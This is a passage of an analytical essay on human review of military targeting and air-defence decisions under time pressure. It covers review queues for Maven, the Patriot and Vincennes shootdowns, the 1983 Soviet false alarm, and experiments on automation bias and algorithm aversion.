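When a reviewer's load rises from 80% to 95%, the number of targets rises by less than a fifth, but the wait becomes almost five times as long. A reviewer with little spare time needs hours to clear a burst of targets, and another burst usually arrives before they finish. If every check took exactly ten minutes, the waits would be half as long but would grow by the same proportion.

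A mobile launcher will not stay put for three hours, so the reviewer has a strong incentive to hurry. Cutting each check from ten minutes to eight lowers the load from 95% to 76% and the average wait from 190 minutes to about 25. The commander sees the backlog disappear, but unless the software records it, can't see what the reviewer skipped to save those two minutes, perhaps opening the original report on a building's use.

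Adding a second reviewer works better. With ten-minute checks and the same 5.7 targets an hour, two people sharing one queue would cut the average wait to about three minutes. Each would be idle for more than half the shift, and that spare time would let them handle a burst of targets without rushing. A headquarters can also let low-priority targets expire or limit its own pace.

The figure of 42 minutes is therefore still too high. Twenty people who spent 42 minutes on each of 342 targets would be busy all the time, so a backlog would build up whenever targets came in bunches. Keeping them busy 80% of the time leaves about 34 minutes per target.

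### Twenty people and two thousand

The claim that 20 people using Maven did the work of 2,000 has become the standard evidence for what such software can do. It comes from Probasco's study, which uses the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq as its benchmark. That cell is widely seen as the most efficient in US military history.

The XVIII Airborne Corps matched the Iraq cell during exercises. It developed its version of Maven in this series, called Scarlet Dragon, which begins with basic simulations and builds up to live fire at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed people involved in the project and watched a development exercise in June 2023. The Iraq cell, however, worked in a real war, against an enemy that was trying to hide and among civilians whom a mistake could kill. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Iraqi File* describes a team that rehearsed the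 command arrangements three or four times in Nevada before tracking Scud missiles and other important mobile targets.

The comparison also leaves "performance" undefined. Probasco gives no detection-to-strike times, target numbers or error rates for either cell. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the achievement to 2022, while CSIS attributes it to the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

The 2003 staff count is probably the weakest part of the claim. The U.S. Air Force recorded 1,966 people in the combined air operations centre on 21 March 2003, up from 672 before the war. Probasco's figure of 2,000 is so close to this that it most likely refers to the whole centre. If so, it includes the people who ran the entire air war, which involved about 1,800 aircraft, more than 41,000 flights in 30 days and roughly 1,200 airspace restrictions to manage each day. Only about 43% of the centre's staff had formal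 training for work in such a centre.

Hunting urgent targets was a small part of that job. In those 30 days, the centre directed 156 missions against time-sensitive targets (leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction) and 686 against other dynamic targets, or about 28 missions a day in total. The centre also had to plan tanker flights for a whole theatre and organise rescues of downed crews, which a corps cell assigning targets to artillery in an exercise doesn't have to do. It would be fairer to compare the 20 people with the specialised team in 2003. That ratio would be far smaller than 100 to 1, though it could still be impressive, and according to CSIS the system has improved a great deal since the exercises.

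Nobody has published how long either group in the comparison examined a target, how many bad targets it rejected or how many it let through. At the 2003 rate of 28 missions a day, 20 people would have had eight and a half hours of staff time for each mission. A small cell can check carefully when it has few targets. It would be dangerous for leaders to staff a cell at the level used in the exercise and then give it as many targets as there were on the first day of Epic Fury.

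### Does the faster side win?

Military leaders accept some of this pressure on review because they believe that speed decides wars. Spelled out, their argument has four premises:

1. Software greatly shortens the time between seeing a target and striking it.
2. A force that acts sooner hits targets before they move and keeps the enemy reacting to a situation that has already changed.
3. These gains outweigh the additional mistakes that come with faster decisions.
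4. Opponents are speeding up too, so a force that keeps slow checks will fall behind.

The conclusion is that commands should shorten human checks wherever they are the slowest step.

There is good reason to believe that software saves time, but less reason to accept officials' figures. CSIS calls the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, and cites an unnamed intelligence official who credits language models with a further fivefold gain in targeting speed. The tenfold figure is hard to judge against the Air Force's count for 2003, when coalition aircraft and missiles struck about 19,900 aim points in 30 days, or 663 a day. Excluding close air support and missions in which crews attacked what they found in an assigned area, the average was 144 a day. The tenfold claim is plausible if compared with the lower average, but wrong if compared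 with the higher one. Both comparisons are inexact because a single target can contain several aim points. A day's total also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available and how much planning came before.

The hunt for Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War supports the claim that acting sooner helps, since a careful check is of little use if the target leaves before the check is finished. The coalition could narrow down the area from which Iraq had fired a missile. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, processing the intelligence and getting aircraft into the air then took several hours, and the launcher had always gone by the time they arrived.

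Many targets do not move, however. CENTCOM's list for Epic Fury includes headquarters buildings, missile and drone factories and storage bunkers. A factory will be in the same place tomorrow, so the deadline for checking it depends mostly on the pace the command has chosen. Supporters can answer that hitting many fixed targets at once leaves the enemy no time to disperse or reorganise. Caine said the opening phase was meant to "daze and confuse" Iran's forces. But such an attack does not require fast decisions, because planners can spend months checking 1,000 targets and then strike them all in a day. By Caine's account, much of the first day's attack came from planning of this kind.

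Whether the gains outweigh the mistakes depends on what is scarce. Suppose software reports 100 launchers, of which 70 are real. A 20-minute check removes 22 of the 30 false reports, but 10 of the real launchers drive away during the check, and the missiles fired at them hit empty ground.

| Result | Strike at once | Strike after a 20-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers destroyed if there is a missile for every report | 70 | 60 |
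| Wrong objects struck | 30 | 8 |
| Launchers destroyed if there are only 60 missiles | 42 | 46 |
| Wrong objects struck | 18 | 6 |

The hasty force destroys more launchers when missiles are plentiful, though it also hits nearly four times as many wrong objects. With only 60 missiles, the careful force destroys more launchers and hits fewer wrong objects. These numbers are invented, and a slower check or a more accurate detector would favour the hasty force, but the shortage of missiles is realistic. Stanley himself asked at the September conference whether US supply chains could sustain a campaign like Epic Fury for months or years, and said the Pentagon has tended to underestimate how long wars last.

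Supporters have two replies about accuracy. The first is that delay also kills, since a launcher that escapes may fire at a city. This is true, and it justifies accepting more risk of error for a launcher about to fire than for an empty one on the road. The second is that faster need not mean less careful. CSIS says that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without loss of analytical rigour because people validate the software's labels in the same interface. But the interface only makes careful validation possible, and CSIS gives no measurement of how carefully people do it. The available evidence is not encouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no sign that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Galetta and colleagues conclude more generally that speed tends to prevail over precision when AI supports urgent decisions, though they drew this conclusion from documents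 and did not observe decisions.

Some Chinese military writers share the doubts about accuracy. In October 2026, 中国军网, the website of the People's Liberation Army's newspaper, published *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* (roughly, "The US military uses the Maven system to drive its shift to intelligent warfare") by Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin. They write that in Iran, Maven rapidly screened more than 1,000 key targets and shortened the kill chain to minutes, but that recognition becomes markedly less accurate under jamming, in cities and against deception. They also warn that at a high tempo, the flood of output can overload commanders and make their decisions less efficient. The article is about American practice and does not set out how fast Chinese commanders should decide.

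It does show that China's military is watching how fast the United States can strike, which gives some support to the premise about opponents. On the American side, Feinberg's memo of March 2026 justified investment in Maven by the need to keep a "data-driven decision advantage". If one force cuts its cycle from 60 minutes to ten while its enemy still takes 60, it can act six times for each enemy action. It loses that advantage once the enemy does the same, and both sides then have less time to notice errors. Simonetti and Tripodi discuss where this could lead: "hyperwar", a war so fast that humans make almost none of the decisions.

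They also worry that speed may lead political leaders to find pre-emptive or preventive war attractive "not because they must but because they can", and to stop consulting their expert staffs. Speed could also reduce the need to strike first, because a force able to respond within minutes can wait, but only if it expects to survive the enemy's first blow. When both sides doubt they would survive, shorter decision cycles leave each with less time to find out whether an incident was an accident.

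The fear of falling behind strongly discourages forces from slowing down for human checks, because a force that slows down alone may be at a disadvantage. But the case for shortening checks is much stronger for a launcher preparing to fire than for a bunker that has stood in the same place for ten years. A command that uses the same tempo for both loses review time on the bunker and gains very little.

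### Two ways to spend the time saved

As in ammunition resupply, a staff can use the time that faster software saves for a longer review. In the 12-hour example, a headquarters could double the review from two hours to four and still finish in 4.1 hours, almost three times as fast as before.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco fear that leaders may underestimate the people and time that a judgement needs. Such leaders may cut reviewers and add targets. Both changes reduce the time per item, and their effects multiply. If a command halves its reviewers because the software seems reliable, then doubles its targets because the software can supply them, the time per item falls from 42 minutes to ten and a half, even if nobody decided that checks should be that short.

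## Air defence and nuclear warning: when the attack sets the deadline

A headquarters that has cut its review time can restore it by adding staff or striking fewer targets, but a ship's crew facing an incoming missile can do neither. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes inherent time pressure, where the attack itself sets the deadline, from induced time pressure, where commanders press people to keep up with a machine. A nuclear missile in flight creates the first kind, and Israeli targeting staff in Gaza reportedly experienced the second.

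When the attack sets the deadline, a command has fewer choices, because deciding too late has the same effect as deciding not to fire. A second reviewer helps only if they work at the same time as the first. The command has to make most of its remaining choices before the attack. It can arrange to detect an attack earlier, protect the target so that it survives a hit, hand some steps to software, or decide in advance what to fire at.

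### Seconds available against one missile

A radar 25 metres above the sea first sees a missile flying 5 metres above the waves at a distance of about 30 kilometres, because the curve of the Earth hides it until then. Suppose the ship must destroy the missile at least 6 kilometres away, and its interceptors average 1,000 metres a second. The time left for a person is

decision time = (*R* − *r*) / *v* − *t* − *r* / *u*,

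where *R* is the distance at first detection, *r* the closest acceptable distance for the intercept, *v* the missile's speed and *u* the interceptor's. The remaining term, *t*, covers tracking, identification and launch. The values for these three steps are invented.

| Step | Missile at 300 metres a second | Missile at 900 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| Missile flies from 30 to 6 kilometres | 80 seconds | 27 seconds |
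| Establishing a reliable track | −10 | −10 |
| Identification | −20 | −20 |
| Launch | −4 | −4 |
| Interceptor flies 6 kilometres | −6 | −6 |
| Left for a person to decide | 40 seconds | none (13 seconds short) |

A captain can ask one or two questions in 40 seconds. The time available falls to 19 seconds if the crew wants to be able to take a second shot, allowing 10 seconds to see that the first interceptor has missed and to fire another.

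Against the faster missile, the ship fires too late even if nobody has to approve the shot. If software cut identification from 20 seconds to two, a person would have just under five seconds to decide and would have to trust the software's identification. A more powerful radar on the ship would not help, because the missile is below the horizon. An aircraft that spotted it at 78 kilometres would restore the full 40 seconds.

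### From manual approval to automatic fire

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has two operating modes. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that in semi-automatic mode the system does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the interceptor in flight. This safeguard is weak at short range. In the example above, a supervisor who began checking at launch would have six seconds to decide whether to abort.

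John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where misidentification is much more likely. The Army's original guidance therefore told units not to use automatic mode. That guidance changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complex for people to control every step. Hawley's main objection is that the mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement.

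Aegis links the radars, computers and missiles of US Navy cruisers and destroyers. In its most manual setting, several people have to act before the ship fires a missile. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) records that on the cruiser USS Vincennes, the captain turned a firing key, while a missile supervisor confirmed the order aloud and pressed a separate button. In the most automated setting, Auto-Special, Aegis fires at any track that meets rules the crew entered earlier, unless someone intervenes.

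The name of a mode does not always show whether a weapon can fire. One of the Vincennes's close-in guns was in automatic mode that morning, but "hold fire" was switched on. Such combinations are useful as long as everyone knows which settings are active.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A US Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming directly at them. They sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with a code,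 and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen.

The inquiry traced the error to several earlier faults. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, when they should have covered only those Iraq was known to have, and a jet descending to land matched them. The Tornado's transponder had failed, probably because it lost power, without any warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace.

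If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats but not how to recognise false alarms.

By Hawley's account, commanders then tried to add a human check. They left Patriot in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor found a US Navy F/A-18 with its own seeker and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

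The official summary differs on an important point. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's finding that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and that the centre ordered the launch. Each new report made the operators more confident that the others were right. Hawley's version is more convincing on the mechanism because it explains how they confused a plane with a much faster missile, which the summary does not, and because Hawley's team had read the inquiry documents. In either version, the three sites used the same kind of equipment and shared their reports, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

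Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the invasion. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, compares the nine missiles with some 41,000 coalition flights. Two wrong shots in 41,000 flights is a very low error rate, but enemy missiles were so rare that those two shots made up 18% of engagements, just as the rarity of launchers raised the share of the detector's alerts that were false.

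The board nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because none of the nine missiles caused damage. It recommended more operator control, better links to other air defence systems and repairs to the encrypted IFF mode, which had performed poorly in many exercises. Hawley found that pre-war tests had also revealed Patriot's classification errors, but that the crews' training did not include this information. The Army's inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" a weapon for crews with so little training.

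### What Aegis displayed before the Vincennes fired

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The shootdown is the standard example of a crew erring by ignoring its computer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected the identification.

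The official investigation does not support that description. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in an endorsement to it that Aegis was never advertised as able to identify an aircraft's type. Aegis measured the flight correctly, but people had to identify the aircraft.

| | Data recorded by Aegis | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, 13,500 feet at impact | 7,800 feet and descending |
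| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF reply | Mode III only, used by civilian and military aircraft | Also Mode II, with a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Aircraft type | Beyond the system's abilities | F-14 |

The fighter label probably began with a stray signal. An operator selected the airliner as it took off but left the IFF equipment pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the plane flew on. Bandar Abbas was also a military airfield, and a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the Mode II reply. The operator announced a possible F-14, and another crew member typed that label onto the track on a large screen, which was the only reason the captain's display showed an F-14.

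The large screens could not show altitude, which appeared on smaller readouts at individual consoles. In the last half-minute before the decision, a petty officer kept calling out that the aircraft was descending, although the readout at that console would have shown it climbing. The captain's air defence adviser had a readout directly in front of them but passed the reports on without looking at it. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation for the mistaken reports, meaning that people under stress unconsciously fit new data to what they expect. The altitude of 7,800 feet that some of the crew remembered matches the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it, so they had probably mixed up the order of events.

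There were other chances to catch the mistake. One officer stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain acknowledged him by raising a hand. Two sailors on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, recalled identifying the plane as an airliner, and its captain considered the plane no threat. Meanwhile the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment to the floor of the control room.

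The captain decided to fire about seven minutes after radar detected the plane at 47 nautical miles (87 kilometres), having known of a possible threat for roughly three minutes and 40 seconds. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, estimated that the captain actually had less than a minute to decide. That left time for someone to read one number from a console, but not to reconcile all the evidence.

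The senior officers disagreed about whether the correct altitude would have changed the outcome. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, since the plane was heading for the ship, had not answered repeated warnings and could have attacked even from its true altitude. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. A climbing aircraft could still be hostile, as Crowe said, but the correct altitude would have removed one of the captain's main reasons for believing that an attack had begun.

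The false account also reached the public. Crowe at first said the plane was diving outside its normal air corridor, but it had been climbing inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

Giving operators more control, as the Defense Science Board advised, would have helped against Patriot's wrong classification, but the crew of the Vincennes already had plenty of control and introduced the error themselves. They needed a display that put altitude beside the label, and someone whose job was to challenge the label. The US Navy still has trouble with the second. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the investigation blamed a lack of integrated training,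 weak cohesion in the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser.

### Authorising automatic fire in advance

When there is no time to check each target, the main human decision is when and where to switch on automatic fire, and against what. A commander who switches it on in effect approves every shot the system may take until someone switches it off.

Suppose 40 friendly aircraft will cross a battery's area in the next hour, and automatic fire wrongly hits one in 20,000, roughly the rate of 2003. The expected loss is 0.002 aircraft. Suppose an enemy missile would kill 20 people if it got through, and the battery stops 90% of missiles in automatic mode but only 60% when an operator has to approve each shot. If a missile comes, automatic mode saves six more lives on average than requiring approval.

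| Traffic in that hour | Expected deaths from wrong shots | Chance of attack above which automatic mode saves lives |
|---|---|---|
| 40 military jets with two crew each | 0.004 | about 1 in 1,500 |
| 40 airliners with 290 people each | 0.58 | about 1 in 10 |

The example favours manual control, because it assumes that operators never shoot down a friendly aircraft. Even so, automatic fire is far easier to justify over a battlefield closed to civilian traffic than beside an airport, so the decision to switch it on should depend on what other aircraft are nearby as well as on the threat.

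A commander can reduce the risk further before any attack begins. He or she could limit automatic fire to tracks too fast or too steep to be aircraft, which the broad criteria of 2003 did not ensure. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning planes. Authorisation for automatic fire could also lapse after an hour, or as soon as the battery loses contact with headquarters or lacks current IFF codes. The last two conditions would have ruled out automatic fire by the battery that hit the Tornado. The operator would then watch whether the conditions still hold, which is more manageable than judging each track in seconds.

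Staying alert is also difficult. A general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise a complex automated system, and warns that such a system is fully automatic in practice if its crew is inadequately trained.

Withdrawing the authorisation altogether also carries risks. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force required its own approval for every Patriot shot, even in self-defence. Getting approval often takes longer than a ballistic missile's flight allows, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested in an attack.

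How much time a crew has also depends partly on where a command puts its forces. Aegis's long-range radar normally gives a crew extra time, but Crowe noted that much of this advantage is lost close to a coastal airfield. Nobody on board the Vincennes could extend the captain's deadline. Those who decide where ships patrol can give crews more time by keeping them farther from shore, although a ship protecting tankers in a narrow strait may have to stay close.

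### Nuclear warning and the false alarm of 1983

Amoroso and colleagues write that a nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and that one launched from a submarine near the coast can take half that or less. As an illustration, suppose detection and assessment take five minutes, bringing the leader and advisers together takes another five, and carrying out a launch order takes ten. The leader would then have ten minutes to decide if the missile's flight lasted 30 minutes, and no time if it lasted 15.

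*Army of None*, Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, recounts how close such a decision came in 1983. The Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people, and the country was on alert for retaliation. Just after midnight on 26 September, its satellite warning system, Oko, signalled an American missile launch, and soon four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm because he distrusted the new system, had no confirmation from ground radars and reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket flames.

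Petrov's case supports having a human check such warnings, and is often cited as proof that one should. But Petrov was never certain, and he rejected the data partly because they didn't fit his expectation of how a war would start. The crew of the Vincennes also trusted an expectation over the data, but their expectation was wrong. A human check is most useful when the person has evidence that the machine lacks, such as the empty radar screens in 1983.

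AI could process sensor data faster, reduce errors and detect preparations for a launch. Even a large improvement would leave most alarms false, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million, and the system detects 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. About 1% of its alarms would then be real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, that share would rise to only 9%. False alarms would then occur about once every 270 years, so an officer who saw one would have no experience of the system being wrong. No country has recordings of a large nuclear attack to train or test such a model on.

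Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI would give leaders more time. High average accuracy does not show whether a particular alarm is right. Machine learning systems also make errors that a human would easily avoid, and their reasoning is hard to inspect. With so much at stake, people would have to verify each alarm, which could use up all the time gained. There is little legal guidance on what follows if they miss a false alarm, since scholars have hardly explored whether an honest mistake about being under attack could excuse a nuclear response.

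This argument is persuasive for a system that produces only a verdict, but it slightly overstates the drawback of AI. Officers have to verify warnings from older systems too, as Petrov did, so only the additional checking time offsets the time AI saves. If a model saves two minutes and its alarms take one minute longer to verify, the leader still gains a minute. A model that directs officers to the raw satellite images might even shorten the check. Using one model to combine satellite and radar data into a single probability would be much riskier, because officers could then no longer use one sensor to test the other.

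### What governments have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of decisions on using nuclear weapons. US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in November 2024. Amoroso and colleagues (2026) find that the major nuclear powers seem to agree on it. These are political statements, not treaties, and no inspectors check whether governments keep to them.

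They also leave much of the process open. Nuclear states have not ruled out using AI to identify launches, spot preparations for one or select a response. So a leader could make the final decision personally, as promised, after software had produced the warning and the list of options. A stronger commitment would require confirmation from two kinds of sensor, with their data analysed separately, before anyone treats an alarm as an attack. The United States already looks for confirmation from both satellites and radars, but radars detect a missile later in its flight, so waiting for them leaves the leader less time to decide.

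The 30-minute deadline is also less fixed than an air defence crew's. An interceptor is useless after the missile has hit, but a country can still retaliate after an attack if enough of its weapons survive. Leaders who are confident of this, for instance because of submarines at sea, can wait until explosions confirm the warning. Leaders who fear losing their missiles on the ground have to decide before then, when an error like Oko's can still look like an attack.

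## How people treat machine advice

In 1983 Petrov rightly refused to believe his warning system, and in 2003 a Patriot crew accepted its computer's wrong classification. Such cases show that people can accept or reject a machine's advice, but not how often they do each. Psychologists distinguish automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output more than its reliability warrants, from algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is right.

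Automation bias can lead to an error of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a lorry the software has mislabelled as a launcher. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software raised no alert. If a launcher under a camouflage net never appears on the map, an officer who relies on the map won't send a drone to look for it.

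Researchers cannot tell from an officer's approval rate whether the officer relies on machine advice too much or too little. An officer who approves 90 of 100 recommendations may have rejected the ten bad ones or ten good ones. Researchers also need to know which recommendations were right, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

### Why people stop checking

People hand mental work to software partly to save effort, a practice psychologists call cognitive offloading. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the ideal result, in which staff leave technical details to the system and spend more time on strategic choices and on complying with the law of war. Offloading becomes automation bias when staff also stop judging whether the system's output is right.

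Checking is also unrewarding when a tool is usually right. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) draw on theories of attention that say people look where they expect to find something useful. A reviewer who has opened the records behind 200 correct markers expects to learn little from checking the next. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with constantly accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied.

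Suppose a tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations and its users catch 60, so 40 get through. A better tool makes only ten errors in 1,000, but its users are so used to agreeing with it that they catch only one. Nine errors get through instead of 40, so the better tool is still an improvement. However, its users catch one error in ten instead of six in ten, so a commander can hardly count on them as a second safeguard.

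A recommendation can also influence people who do check it. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) treats the recommendation as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust as they think. People in a hurry may stop adjusting too early and end up close to the machine's answer.

Sometimes people can't check a machine's advice. An officer without clearance for an intercept can't tell whether it supports the marker on the map. If the officer approves the target, that is less a lapse of attention than a result of how the headquarters organises its work. Kahn and colleagues similarly attribute errors to decisions higher up, not to an operator's bias, when the errors result from procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

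### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. The cadets took part in May 2025 during a compulsory course in international relations, and 45% of those invited completed the survey. The public sample came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. To match the cadets, the researchers kept only people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

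Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they identified ten aircraft under limits of ten or seven seconds, with parts of the image obscured. The last five were harder, and one of the three features could be completely hidden.

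In eight of the nine experimental conditions, participants gave a first answer, then received advice and could keep or change their answer. In the other condition, they got no advice and couldn't revise their answer. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained for these circumstances or as still undergoing testing. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct.

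Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds, in which participants could verify the answer themselves. They counted an error when someone switched to a wrong answer the AI had recommended.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switches to wrong AI advice, as a share of all analysed trials | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
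| Predicted rate of such switches when the AI advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| No switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all analysed trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The rates of 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public understate the risk from a bad recommendation, because their denominator includes trials in which the advice was correct. The predicted rates of 8.3% and 18.2% are more useful for judging what happens when the machine is wrong. They come from a statistical model that adjusts for AI knowledge, attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex. On either measure, the cadets made this error less than half as often as the public.

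Even the higher rates include people who could not switch to the AI's wrong answer because they had already chosen it. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, about 77% of the cadets and 52% of the public were right before they saw the wrong advice. On that assumption, roughly 11% of the cadets who had been right switched to the wrong answer, compared with 35% of the public. But 52% is barely better than guessing between two options, and people who are guessing have little reason to keep their first answer.

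Kahn and colleagues label the last row of the table algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The counts do not support this conclusion. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which would give about 524 trials, close to the 516 analysed. The analysis therefore seems to include every easier trial with AI advice, whether or not the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer. About half of the advice was correct, which is about 258 cases for the cadets. If all 229 cases in the last row were real rejections, the cadets would have rejected almost 90% of the correct advice.

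The count much more likely includes people who had already answered correctly and kept their answer when the AI agreed, so the 44% and 45% don't measure aversion. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the survey called the source well tested, but whether the source was a human or an AI made little difference. They were relying on a claim they couldn't verify, and in the experiment a "well tested" source was as likely to be wrong as an untested one. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the description were accurate.

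The researchers suggest that military education explains the cadets' better results, but admit they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, but AI knowledge did not predict errors once the researchers controlled for the other factors. Selection, motivation or greater skill at the task could also explain part of the difference, although the analysis controlled for practice scores.

Cadets are also not serving staff, and the two surveys took place three years apart, during which many people first used AI chatbots. The experiment did not test errors of omission. It also cannot isolate the effect of time pressure, because everyone had a short time limit and the images varied in difficulty. All participants answered before they saw any advice, whereas an officer looking at a Maven screen may see the software's label first.

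Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's full survey of 9,000 people, published in 2024, found that automation bias varied with knowledge of AI in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject tend to be overconfident, rather than declining steadily as knowledge increased. The answers date from 2022, so the study is better evidence for that pattern than for how much people trust AI today.

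### Experiments with Israeli and Australian personnel

The largest recent military study found aversion to machine advice rather than bias toward it. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a detailed replica of an AI targeting system. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reports that the study's two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel and found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

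*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study Shereshevsky conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision support system. More detailed information closed this gap. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

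The result corrects the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to a machine. But it compares trust in two sources and does not show whether people trusted either too much. If participants approved 95% of strikes on human advice and 85% on machine advice, they would show aversion to the machine but could still approve most of its bad recommendations. An experiment also cannot easily reproduce the tenth hour of a shift with a backlog of targets.

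A smaller Australian study tested how on-screen labels from computer vision software affect decisions to shoot. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked trainee officers to act as gunners protecting a reconnaissance team. In each of 12 video clips, a person appeared holding a weapon or a harmless object, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. The clips carried a correct label, a wrong label or no label.

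The labels made no significant difference for the 54 trainees in the first round. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred it for a second group of 27. The share of correct decisions fell from 78% to 69%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

The trainees needed help with one set of clips, in which the harmless object was an oddly shaped camera that many mistook for a weapon. When the footage was clear, the person wore military clothing and the label was wrong, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% for a rifle but only 32% for the camera. Yet correct labels did not significantly improve decisions in these clips. Most participants were confident in their choices, even the wrong ones. This suggests that people may disregard a label if they trust their own eyes, though with a group of only 27, the study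 could have missed a sizeable effect.

### Advice under a deadline

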